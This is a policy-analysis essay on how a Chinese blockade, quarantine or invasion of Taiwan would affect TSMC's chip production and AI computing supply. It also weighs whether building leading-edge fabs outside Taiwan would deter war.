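TSMC still expects to build most of its new plants in Taiwan. In July it added $100 billion to its investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion, and in October Wei said the company was also looking at sites in Texas. But he expected it to build 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six plants abroad, which would put about 70% of the new plants in Taiwan. TSMC also expects to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, before any Arizona fab is due to use that process.

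Cost is probably a smaller obstacle than time to building leading-edge fabs outside Taiwan. 张 reports that TSMC expected its new foreign fabs to lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years. TSMC can afford that, with a gross margin of about 66%. But its first Arizona fab, announced in 2020, took more than four years to reach volume production. TSMC says that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching full output now takes five to seven years. Money alone could not replace Taiwan's fabs within a year or two of an attack.

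### How an attack could stop production

Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy. It shut its last operating nuclear reactor in May 2025, and natural gas now generates nearly half of its electricity. The gas arrives by ship as liquefied natural gas, which is hard to store for long, and the law requires importers to hold only about 11 days' supply. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of the island's electricity.

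The disruption of Middle Eastern shipping in spring 2026 tested this system. On 16 April TSMC told investors that Taiwan's government had secured enough LNG to last until at least the end of May and was looking for more in other regions. The company also had stocks of helium and hydrogen and expected no near-term interruption. The test was mild because Taiwan could still receive cargoes from Australia and the United States, whereas a blockade would threaten deliveries from everywhere at once.

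A blockade is a military operation to close ports and airspace, and international law treats it as an act of war. China could instead begin with a quarantine, in which its coast guard claims to be enforcing Chinese law and makes ships submit to inspection. *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* (2024), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, argued that China might find this more attractive than a blockade. It could let most ships through and still establish that it decides who trades with Taiwan.

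A quarantine might leave chip exports almost untouched at first, since accelerators are light and valuable and usually leave by air. The fabs would be at risk if inspectors delayed LNG tankers or if shipowners and insurers judged the voyage too dangerous. China could also tighten or loosen the inspections from week to week, making it hard for other governments to say when it had crossed the line.

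Missiles could stop production much faster. TSMC's main fabs stand in a few science parks along the west coast, within easy range of the mainland, and depend on substations, gas terminals and water supplies whose locations are also known. A strike could disrupt production without hitting a fab directly. The machines position patterns to within a few nanometres, and each wafer spends months moving between them, so a shock or a power cut can ruin work in progress. An earthquake in January 2025 did no serious structural damage to TSMC's fabs but cost the company about NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million), mostly in scrapped wafers.

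An invasion would probably combine all of these. China would want to cut Taiwan off and destroy its air defences before landing troops, so the fabs would lose power, supplies and staff well before soldiers reached them. Other countries would lose a captured fab's output whether or not China could run it.

Epoch AI puts packaging about 8 weeks before an accelerator ships, so units that had already left Taiwan could keep reaching customers for up to about two months after an attack. After that, buyers would have only existing stocks and whatever companies could make elsewhere.

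### What the US and Taiwanese governments expect

US intelligence agencies judged in their annual threat assessment of March 2026 that China's leaders were not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. They thought a landing would be extremely difficult and might well fail, especially if the United States intervened. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had stated in its annual report on China's armed forces that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. These judgments are compatible because China can seek that capability without planning to invade in 2027.

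Taiwan's government tends to stress how little time it might have before an attack. The defence ministry warned in its October 2025 defence report that China could turn an exercise into a real attack. The following month President Lai Ching-te said that China aimed to be ready by 2027 to take Taiwan by force. In August 2024 the ministry had told parliament that China still lacked the equipment for a full invasion but had other options, such as inspecting foreign cargo ships. At the end of December 2025 Chinese forces practised blockading Taiwan's main ports.

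These assessments are less reassuring about chip supply than they look. They mostly doubt an invasion because it would be hard to land and supply an army, but a blockade or quarantine would not require landing one.

### The CSIS war games

CSIS has published the best-known public war games of an invasion and a blockade of Taiwan. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, simulates a Chinese landing in 2026. Players moved ships, aircraft and ground units under combat rules based on history and operations research. The designers ran the game 24 times, varying assumptions such as whether Japan entered the war and how well American missiles worked against ships.

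In most runs, Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing, and Taiwan remained self-governing. But the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and thousands of people, and China lost most of its landing fleet. When Taiwan had to fight alone, China won. The designers concluded that American forces would need to use bases in Japan and that Taiwan would need its weapons before the fighting began, because no one could resupply it during the war, whereas Ukraine's allies had been able to send supplies by land.

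A successful defence of Taiwan would not save the chip supply, and governments that fought to protect the fabs could have to do without their output for a long time. The war game did not model fabs, but even in the runs that ended well, Taiwan spent weeks under attack with its ports closed, its economy damaged, and no electricity or basic services.

*Lights Out?* (2025), by the same three researchers, reports on 26 games simulating a blockade. In 21 of them, the designers fixed in advance how far each side would escalate. China's levels ranged from boarding merchant ships, through using submarines and mines, to open attacks at sea and a wider war. In the other five, the players could escalate as they wished.

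Energy was Taiwan's weakest point. If no ships got through, Taiwan would run out of natural gas in about 10 days, coal in about seven weeks and oil in about 20 weeks. Before the coal ran out, the government would have to ration electricity among homes, hospitals, the armed forces and industry. It might keep supplying the fabs for a while because they earn so much foreign currency, but that would be hard to justify in a city without light or refrigeration, particularly if Taiwan could not export their chips.

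The researchers did not think a blockade would be an easy or safe choice for China. Convoys could bring in enough supplies to keep Taiwan going, but with considerable losses of ships and lives. Every free game involved casualties, and some escalated into strikes on Chinese, American or Japanese territory. These results come from a small number of games and depend on what the designers and players thought reasonable. The energy figures are more reliable because they follow from Taiwan's stocks and its rate of consumption.

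### Estimates of the economic loss

The consultancy Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity a year at risk. The estimate covered direct disruption, mainly to companies that need Taiwanese chips, and left out sanctions, military escalation and later effects on the wider economy, so it is closer to a minimum than a forecast.

Bloomberg Economics modelled more of these effects in January 2024. In its war scenario, the United States is drawn into the fighting, the world loses Taiwan's chips, and shipping, trade with China and financial markets suffer. The first-year cost is about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output. In its blockade scenario, the cost is 5% of world output.

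| Estimate | What happens | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War | −6.7% | −16.7% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade | −3.3% | −8.9% |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, 2022 | Blockade | −11% | −16% |

The percentages are changes in each country's economic output. The third row comes from a confidential study for the American chip industry, which The New York Times described and Finviz summarises. The study's estimate of the American loss from a blockade is more than three times Bloomberg's. The gap probably reflects different assumptions about how completely a blockade would cut off chips and how easily companies could do without them. The damage can be many times the value of the missing chips, as happened on a small scale in the Nexperia shortage.

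All of these estimates also predate most of the spending on AI. TSMC's revenue was $122 billion in 2025, and the company expects about 44% more in 2026, or roughly $176 billion. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter. An interruption now would stop a much larger investment boom than the forecasters had in mind, although the new fabs in Arizona and elsewhere would soften the loss of some other chips.

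### Would anyone be warned?

The 1946 board wanted a seizure to be obvious so that other countries had time to respond. If China were going to invade Taiwan, its preparations would probably warn other countries before any plant was seized. China would have to gather landing ships and civilian ferries, move troops and ammunition to the coast and prepare hospitals for the wounded. Commercial satellites could photograph much of this. In 2021, the United States noticed Russia's preparations to attack Ukraine and warned its allies about three months before the invasion.

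Many governments doubted that warning, and Taiwan's defence ministry fears that China could make its own preparations harder to interpret by holding large exercises every year. A warning triggered by China seizing the fabs would come too late to resolve such doubts, because the war would have been under way for days or weeks by the time Chinese soldiers reached Hsinchu.

A blockade would not set off an alarm that depends on seizure, because nobody would seize the plants. TSMC would still own and staff its fabs, and production would stop when the electricity, gases or chemicals ran out. An international observer at a plant could report only that the machines had stopped, long after warships had appeared outside the ports.

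## What could a state do with a chip plant it had seized?

If Chinese troops captured TSMC's fabs undamaged, China would get the chips and unfinished wafers inside them, which might hold more AI computing power than Huawei makes in a year. But it could probably keep the leading-edge lines running for only weeks or a few months, because they depend on parts, chemicals and engineers from countries that would oppose the seizure. The seizure would mainly deprive other countries of chips.

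### What a fab needs to keep running

"Nobody can control TSMC by force," Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, told CNN in the summer of 2022. He explained that the fabs need a constant connection to the outside world for chemicals, materials, spare parts and help with diagnosing faults (van Gerven, *TSMC chairman*). The fabs do need these things, though Liu had a motive to stress this, since he also hoped that the prospect of economic turmoil in China would make people there "think twice" (Taipei Times, 2022).

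TSMC and its suppliers don't publish how long each stock would last, so the times below are rough estimates for a fab that was running normally when deliveries stopped.

| Input | Who supplies it | How long the fab might run without it | Could China replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Taiwan's power stations | Minutes, apart from backup power for safety systems | Yes, once it controlled the grid and could bring in fuel |
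| Process engineers | TSMC's own staff | Days, if most of them stayed away | Partly, with engineers from SMIC |
| EUV parts and service | ASML and its suppliers | Weeks, or a few months with parts stripped from other machines | No |
| Photoresist | Mostly Japanese firms | Weeks to a few months | Only for older processes |
| Gases | Linde, Air Liquide and others | Weeks for most, though plants on site can separate nitrogen from air | Mostly |
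| Photomasks | TSMC's mask shops, using imported blanks | Months, for chips already in production | Not for EUV |
| Design files | Designers such as NVIDIA | Indefinitely, for existing chips | Yes, but adapting its own designs could take a year or more |

The fab stops when any essential input runs out. After electricity and staff, the first to run out would probably be parts for the EUV machines. These machines quickly stop working without ASML's spares, according to people familiar with them quoted in a May 2024 Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. ASML meets more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours, so its customers have little reason to keep large stocks.

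However, ASML manages this by storing parts close to its customers, and an invader might capture those stores too. TRUMPF, the German company that makes the lasers for EUV machines, also has a spare-parts centre in Taiwan. It does the roughly 5% of laser repairs that ASML cannot. By using these stores and stripping some machines for parts, an invader might keep a shrinking number of machines running for some months.

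Photoresist is another likely bottleneck because it spoils in storage, usually within a year. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of EUV photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea. Korean chipmakers hurried to find other supplies, but Japan approved some shipments the following month, so nobody learned how long the fabs could have run without Japanese shipments.

Gases are less of a problem for China, which is a large producer of neon. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a forecasting paper, lists a loss of neon imports as one of the things that could shut TSMC's fabs after an invasion. Ukraine supplied about half of chipmakers' neon until Russia's invasion closed its two main producers in 2022, but the world's fabs kept running on stocks and other suppliers.

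It is harder to predict what the engineers would do. Some would flee and some would refuse to work, but others would have families and mortgages in Taiwan and might stay. An occupying army could force them to come to work, but it would have trouble telling whether a ruined batch of wafers came from a mistake or sabotage, since a process with hundreds of steps can go wrong even when everyone is trying to make it work.

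### How long would conversion take?

A leading-edge wafer takes roughly three to four months to pass through the fab, and its dies take about another 16 weeks to reach a customer in finished accelerators. Even with every machine working, the conversion time for accelerators made from new wafers would therefore be about seven or eight months.

This is a little faster than the year or more that the 1946 board allowed for an atomic plant. But a seized fab might run out of EUV parts before it finished any wafer started after the seizure.

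A seized fab could finish some of its wafers even after its EUV machines failed, because EUV light is used for a chip's finest patterns, which are in the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and the fab makes those first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wafer takes four months and needs EUV only in the first two, and that the EUV machines fail one month after the seizure. No wafer started after the seizure would get all its EUV layers. But wafers that were at least a month old at the seizure would, and those are three-quarters of the wafers in the fab. If everything else worked for another two months, all of these could become chips. The fab would appear to be still in production, but it would only be finishing wafers started before the seizure.

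A takeover without fighting might go better for China. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which China disrupts traffic to Taiwan until TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, then offers to buy 51% of the company and to protect shipping once the deal closes. The stake would cost about $153 billion at that valuation. The staff might stay, and the plants would have power and need no conversion to keep making their existing products.

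Foreign governments could still ban exports to the company. The Nexperia dispute showed that legal control of one part of a supply chain doesn't give control of the other parts. The 2023 forecasting paper also notes a slower problem, which is that even after a peaceful takeover, companies might stop investing in new Taiwanese fabs because the future would be so uncertain.

### Could someone switch the machines off?

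ASML and TSMC can disable EUV machines if China invades Taiwan, according to anonymous sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024). ASML assured the Dutch government that it could do this remotely, and the government has simulated an invasion to assess the risks. Both companies declined to comment.

It is hard to know how much to rely on the reported shutoff. An invader might cut communications before anyone gave the order, and someone would have to decide that an attack had begun. The shutoff also covers only EUV machines, so it would not disable most of a fab's equipment.

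Still, disabling a machine has a large advantage over blowing it up, since the owner could presumably switch it on again if the invasion failed. A false alarm would also do less harm. A mistaken shutoff might stop TSMC's production for some days and spoil a lot of wafers, which would be expensive, but the company could recover.

### The proposal to threaten destruction

Some American writers wanted to go further. In *Broken Nest*, published in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris (2021) argued that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, and that an American threat to fight was therefore losing credibility. They wanted to threaten China with the loss of things it valued more than the island, above all economic growth.

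McKinney and Harris's main proposal was a threat to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. China would then lose its most important chip supplier in the middle of a war. In 2020, only 6% of the chips it used were made there. To make the threat believable, they suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the plants once an invasion was confirmed. They also wanted plans to evacuate the engineers, sanctions on chip exports to China and, for greater effect, Taiwanese missiles aimed at Chinese fabs. They cited as a precedent Sweden's threat to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War.

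In the other half of their plan, the United States would reassure China by restating that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence, so that China would not feel it had to act before it was too late.

McKinney and Harris correctly expected the Taiwanese to have "grave concerns". In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators that destroying the fabs was unnecessary because TSMC could not continue production without ASML's equipment and other foreign components. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that even if China got hold of the golden hen, it would not lay golden eggs. In 2023, after an American congressman publicly mentioned the idea of blowing up TSMC, Taiwan's defence minister said that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone destroying the island's facilities.

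The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* agrees with Chen that cutting off foreign equipment and support would be enough. It also doubts that threatening to destroy the plants would deter China, which wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips. It notes that Chinese officials already use the threat to portray America as ready to sacrifice Taiwan. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their own missiles, and prefers an embargo on chips for China.

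According to The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan's Semiconductors are Irrelevant*, McKinney gave another reason to destroy the plants in a later article, arguing that captured EUV machines could help China develop its own chipmaking. This is a better argument than the one about punishment, because Chinese engineers could take a captured machine apart even if an embargo stopped it from printing chips.

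The punishment argument has also weakened since 2021, at least for AI. Export controls have pushed China to rely more on its own accelerators, so losing TSMC would hurt its AI companies less than American ones. And if China wanted to deprive its rivals of chips, Taiwan would help it by destroying the fabs. A semiconductor analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware suggests that China might plan to destroy TSMC's fabs rather than capture them. There is little public evidence of such a plan, but if China had one, Taiwan's threat to destroy the fabs would not deter it.

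### What China could supply itself

China could replace much of what a fab uses, but lithography is the biggest gap. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) describes strong Chinese sales of etching and deposition machines, but output of only five deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130. DUV machines are the older type and use light of a longer wavelength. By July 2026 China had started producing its own immersion version, which sharpens the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026).

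China's EUV machines are still experimental. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen that filled nearly a whole factory floor. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

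In October 2026 a Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML needed 250 watts for volume production. The company promises a commercial product within three to five years, but *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said China had announced an advanced DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of a fab using it for mass production.

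Whichever forecast is right, China couldn't service TSMC's EUV machines today. But capturing them might help it develop its own sooner than forecast. The Shenzhen team built its prototype partly with components from old ASML machines, and according to Reuters it has struggled most to get optics like ZEISS's. ASML had shipped more than 200 EUV machines by May 2024, and TSMC had bought more than anyone else. Each contains a set of ZEISS mirrors, which would still be there after a remote shutoff. The team couldn't learn how to polish such mirrors just by measuring them, but it could at least use the captured ones in its own machines.

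SMIC could also take over some of TSMC's older production. TSMC's original 7-nanometre process used no EUV, and SMIC already makes chips of that class. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's newest process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the 3-nanometre process that TSMC uses for NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

Estimates of how much China makes at this level vary widely. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a figure of fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, and a target of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put SMIC's capacity for these processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Part of the gap may be the difference between capacity and actual output.

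A captured TSMC fab would give Huawei more logic dies, but these might not help China much. Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's output of accelerators. Huawei has used up much of its stockpile of foreign memory, and with Chinese memory alone, its output of computing power could stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's until 2028.

### The chips already inside

Chips and wafers on the site would be China's quickest gain, because they need the least work. Nobody publishes how many there are, but we can make a rough estimate from NVIDIA's output. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Fabs finish the dies about eight weeks before packaging, so about eight weeks' worth of NVIDIA's dies should be waiting to be packaged at any time. If production were even through the year, those dies would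 equal 3.5 million H100s.

Most of these dies would be in Taiwan. Huawei's total output in 2026 comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, so if China could use all the waiting dies, it would gain about four years of Huawei's production at that rate. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and computers they used abroad, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

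China probably could not use all the dies it seized. They still need memory, which China lacks, and packaging, which would be hard to restart in a war. TSMC's packaging lines must hold some memory stacks for current orders, but probably not eight weeks' worth. The most useful finds would be accelerators that already have their memory attached and only need to be tested or shipped. TSMC might also fly out or destroy its most valuable stock if it had enough warning.

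The 1946 board wanted stocks of bomb material kept small for much the same reason. For a chipmaker, that would mean moving finished dies and accelerators out of Taiwan as quickly as possible, though the unfinished wafers would have to stay.

### What everyone else would lose

A seizure would mostly affect the countries that had been buying the chips. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which players act out competition over advanced AI. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized TSMC's fabs. This always set Western AI companies back considerably, but it helped China only in games where it managed to restart production. The players' choices are not a forecast, but the pattern fits what is known about the fabs.

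How much a stoppage matters depends on how fast the world is adding chips. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. If it had always grown at that rate, the total capacity ever sold would also double every nine months, so half of today's total would have been sold in the past nine months. The capacity sold over any *T* months would make up 1 − 2^(−*T*/9) of the total at the end of them.

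This gives about 60% for twelve months and about 21% for three. Growth was faster in 2023, so the steady rate is a simplification. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* separately reports that total capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which means about 62% of it was less than a year old.

By the same formula, if sales of new chips stopped for a year, the world would have about 60% less capacity at the end of that year than it otherwise would have. The next table also gives the shortfall if plants outside Taiwan can supply a tenth or half of the planned output, including its planned growth. The figures leave out finished accelerators that could keep arriving for up to two months, and any chips that wear out.

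| Length of stoppage | Capacity missing, with no other plants | With a tenth made elsewhere | With half made elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 19% | 10% |
| 6 months | 37% | 33% | 19% |
| 12 months | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| 24 months | 84% | 76% | 42% |

A stoppage would not take away anyone's existing computers, so it would hurt a company counting on a new data centre next year much more than one that already had its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so American companies would start any stoppage far ahead.

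*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would damage Western AI much more than China's and could give China a decisive advantage. The first claim is very likely true, because SMIC makes most of China's accelerators and would keep making them. But a decisive advantage would take a long time to build. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would need 26 years to produce as much computing power as NVIDIA is making in 2026. Even if Huawei doubled its output every year from 2027, it would not reach that total until 2030, and by then some of the new fabs and packaging plants in America and Japan should be working.

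Captured stock or memory plants would shorten this. A country might also gain an advantage through better AI software, even without the most chips. But the loss of Taiwan would probably slow the American side for years before it put China ahead.

### How this changes the 1946 plan

In 1946 the danger was that a state that seized a plant would gain bomb material, but the other host states would have had time to respond while it converted the plant. When a state seizes chip plants, the others start losing chips on the first day, or about two months later if they have accelerators on the way. That loss doesn't depend on how long the state takes to convert the plants.

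The usual answers to seizure are an embargo, a remote shutoff or explosives. Any of these could keep China from making chips in a captured fab, but none would supply chips to other countries, which would need duplicate plants for that.

In one respect, duplicating plants across countries works better for chips than it would have for bombs. A fab in Arizona or South Korea already makes the chips its customers want, so the host government would not have to seize and convert it. The other countries hosting atomic plants would have had to seize and convert theirs to make bombs.

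But the plants must be ready before the seizure, since they take years to build, and they must cover every step of production. If half of the world's accelerator dies came from outside Taiwan but only a tenth of the packaging did, the loss after a year would be 54%, not 30%.

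## Would spreading leading-edge plants make war over Taiwan less likely?

Spreading leading-edge plants would probably make war over Taiwan a little less likely if the United States stayed as willing to defend the island as it is now. Plants elsewhere would reduce the harm China could do to its rivals by attacking, but they would also reduce the harm to China and give Americans less reason to fight. Even a small drop in the chance of American intervention could outweigh the benefit, because a war with the United States would probably harm China far more than losing some chips.

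### What the silicon shield is supposed to do

People who say that a "silicon shield" protects Taiwan usually mean either that the United States would fight to keep its supply of chips or that China would not risk losing its own. The journalist Craig Addison, who popularised the phrase, began with the American argument in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000). Taiwan had become the third-largest maker of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan, and he argued that an attack would cut off companies such as IBM, Dell and Cisco from their suppliers and wipe trillions of dollars off share prices. The United States had never promised to go to war for Taiwan, but Addison thought its dependence made it "highly probable" that it would. He compared Taiwan to Kuwait, arguing that the coalition that drove out the Iraqi army in 1991 was mainly protecting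 the world's oil supply.

Addison's evidence was thin. In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area after China test-fired missiles in the Taiwan Strait, and he took this as a warning against disrupting Taiwan's exports. But the US Navy had also moved into the strait in 1950, when Taiwan had no chip industry. The comparison with Kuwait is also flawed. Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells as they left, and firefighters had put out all the fires by November 1991. Nobody could repair a wrecked leading-edge fab that quickly, so fighting for Taiwan might not preserve the chip supply.

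The argument about China's own losses came later. According to Taipei Times (2009), Addison by then believed that an attack would be self-destructive for China because the world economy had come to depend so heavily on chips. TSMC's Mark Liu made much the same point in 2022, according to Taipei Times (2022).

Taiwan's president at the time, Tsai Ing-wen, had called the chip industry a "silicon shield" in her *Foreign Affairs* essay *Taiwan and the Fight for Democracy* (Tsai 2021). She wrote that Taiwan could use it to protect itself and others against authoritarian governments that tried to disrupt supply chains. This is much vaguer than Addison's claim, because she did not predict that the United States would fight or that China would hold back. She also described Taiwan's spending on mobile anti-ship missiles and its plans for better-trained reserves, and wrote that Taiwan did not take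 its partners' support for granted.

A more recent version of this argument concerns TSMC's suppliers. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that peace depends less on how much countries trade than on whether they trade things that nobody can replace. Russia redirected its energy exports after 2022, and much of what it wanted in Ukraine, such as gas and farmland, is useful to whoever holds the territory. A fab is useful only with machines from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan and software from the United States. If TSMC could make chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, Pham and Scholten say, China would have an incentive to invade, because it could seize the fabs and run them.

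This version of the shield would still work if leading-edge plants were spread out. A new fab in Arizona would not help China run a captured one in Hsinchu, because both would need ASML. But the prospect of gaining little from the captured plants might not deter a government that wants Taiwan for other reasons.

### Do chips matter to Beijing?

The Chinese Communist Party has claimed Taiwan since it took power in 1949, 38 years before TSMC opened. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 lists the circumstances in which the government may use force, such as Taiwan's secession or the end of any hope of peaceful unification, and none of them concerns the economy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026, argues that Beijing would want unification regardless of what the island could offer economically, and that Xi Jinping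 has tied his personal legacy to it.

It also reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at foreign fabs, including TSMC's. The Council on Foreign Relations sees this as evidence that China isn't after Taiwan's plants, since a government that meant to rely on them would be unlikely to steer its companies away from them. That seems right, but the proposal is not entirely reassuring, because a government preparing for war would also want its companies to stop relying on a supplier that the war would probably shut down.

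Jared McKinney, who had proposed with Peter Harris that Taiwan threaten to destroy its fabs, thinks the point about history misunderstands deterrence. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) accepts that China wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips. But he argues that China has not invaded in 75 years because the costs have outweighed the benefits, and that the chip industry has been part of that calculation for the past 25 years. China can want Taiwan for political reasons and still weigh what an invasion would do to its economy.

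The public evidence that Chinese leaders think about chips in this way is weak. McKinney cites Chen Wenling, a prominent economist who called in June 2022 for China to seize TSMC to secure its industry. He also cites the columnist Chen Feng, who described Taiwan's chip industry as a possible way out of the middle-income trap, in which a country's growth stalls before it becomes rich. But Chen Feng was writing about peaceful unification, and neither speaks for the leadership. McKinney does not consider these examples conclusive, and he thinks Donald Trump probably overstated the case in 2024 by calling the plants the apple of Xi's eye.

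China's Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page reply to the proposal to threaten the fabs. The reply shows that officials noticed the proposal and saw a chance to make Taiwanese people distrust the United States, but it is weak evidence of how much the fabs would matter in a decision to go to war. Beijing probably wants Taiwan mostly for reasons other than chips, though chips could make up a larger share of the losses it expects from a war.

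It is similarly doubtful that American interest in Taiwan depends on chips. An opinion article in Taipei Times (2025) calls the silicon shield a myth that harms Taiwan, because Washington has tried to keep the island out of Communist hands since 1945, long before it made chips. This somewhat oversimplifies the history. In January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would not intervene to protect Taiwan, and he changed his mind only when the Korean War began that June. But American interest in the island is still decades older than TSMC, so it would presumably not disappear if TSMC became less important.

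### How spreading the plants could prevent a war

The simplest argument for dispersal, that it would leave less to capture, is also the weakest, at least for chips. TSMC still plans to build mostly in Taiwan, so the island will have more to capture in 2030 than it has now, even if its share of the world's plants falls. China also probably could not run the captured plants for long.

A better argument is that spreading the plants would reduce the damage China could do to its rivals by attacking Taiwan. If China sees itself in a race with the United States over AI, it would gain from cutting off American companies' supply of accelerators, even if every fab on the island were destroyed. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, raises this danger as part of a wider plan for handling advanced AI. It treats Taiwan as a chokepoint in the supply of AI chips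 and recommends building fabs in the United States. Plants in other countries would reduce China's gain without threats or destruction.

Some Americans had earlier argued, on broader grounds, for moving production. RealClearPolicy's *Revive Taiwan's 'Silicon Shield'* (2022) argued that bringing TSMC's research and much of its leading-edge capacity to the United States would strengthen deterrence by changing the relative costs of an attack. It predicted that this would take far more American money than Congress was then proposing.

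Dispersal would also give governments more time in a crisis. At present a Chinese blockade could stop most accelerator production within weeks, and an American president might feel pressed to break it at once, perhaps by firing on Chinese ships. If plants elsewhere could supply half of the planned output, the world would lose only about half as much computing capacity in a stoppage. The loss would still be serious, but there would be time to negotiate or organise convoys. China would have less hope of frightening other governments into concessions with a short blockade.

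### How it could invite an attack

China would also lose less by attacking, mostly because its trading partners would suffer less. China sells goods to countries that need Taiwan's chips, and if those countries had other sources, their economies would shrink less and they could buy more from China. China itself could not buy chips from Arizona during a war, since the United States would ban the sales. The reduction in China's losses could matter a lot, because Bloomberg Economics expected a war to cut China's output by more than twice the percentage it would cut America's.

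Export controls are already reducing what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. A December 2022 article in Taipei Times warned that cutting China off completely from advanced chips could leave it with nothing to lose by invading. McKinney makes the same argument in more detail, reasoning that a war cannot deprive China of chips it has already learned to do without. He adds that if China's efforts to replace foreign chips fail, seizing Taiwan might look like the only way to catch up.

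This worry fits the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory, as Pham and Scholten summarise it, that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue, and that a government that depends on trade but expects to lose it may prefer war. Japan's decision to attack in 1941, after the United States had cut off its oil, is the usual example. But Japan could capture oil fields in the Dutch East Indies and pump the oil, whereas China could not get a steady supply of chips from captured fabs.

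If the controls have already cut China off from TSMC's best chips, building plants elsewhere can't do much more to reduce what China would lose in a war. The controls may weaken deterrence, but they also make this objection to dispersal less serious.

The most important objection is that if chips are one reason for the United States to defend Taiwan, having other sources would make it less willing to fight. The size of the effect probably depends on how China attacks. In an invasion, most fabs would have stopped before American forces could do much, so intervening could no longer save the chip supply. A blockade or quarantine would leave the fabs undamaged, and reopening the sea routes could restart them. Dependence on Taiwan's chips is therefore a better reason to break a blockade than to fight an invasion, so spreading the plants would probably weaken deterrence of a blockade more than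 deterrence of an invasion.

Dependence on Taiwan's chips gives the United States a reason to defend the island, but not everyone thinks that reason should be as strong as possible. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) warns Americans that this dependence could become a trap. Someone whose greatest fear is a war between nuclear powers might welcome spreading the plants out because it makes American intervention less likely.

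That view can be consistent even if dispersal makes an attack more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a Chinese attack and a 60% chance that the United States would respond by going to war. The chance of a war between the two countries is then 6%. If dispersal raises the chance of an attack to 11% but lowers the chance of intervention to 50%, the chance of war between them falls to 5.5%, though few people in Taiwan would consider this an improvement.

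### How large a fall in American support would matter?

People who disagree about dispersal may agree on most of the facts, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a Chinese leader scores the results of an attack in arbitrary units. Spreading the plants lowers the value to China of its rivals' losses by *A* and lowers China's own losses by *B*. It also lowers the chance of intervention by *q*. Intervention would do China *W* units of harm, so the expected harm from it falls by *qW*.

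Dispersal then lowers the value of an attack to China by *A* but also raises it by *B* + *qW*. It deters on balance only if *A* is greater than *B* + *qW*.

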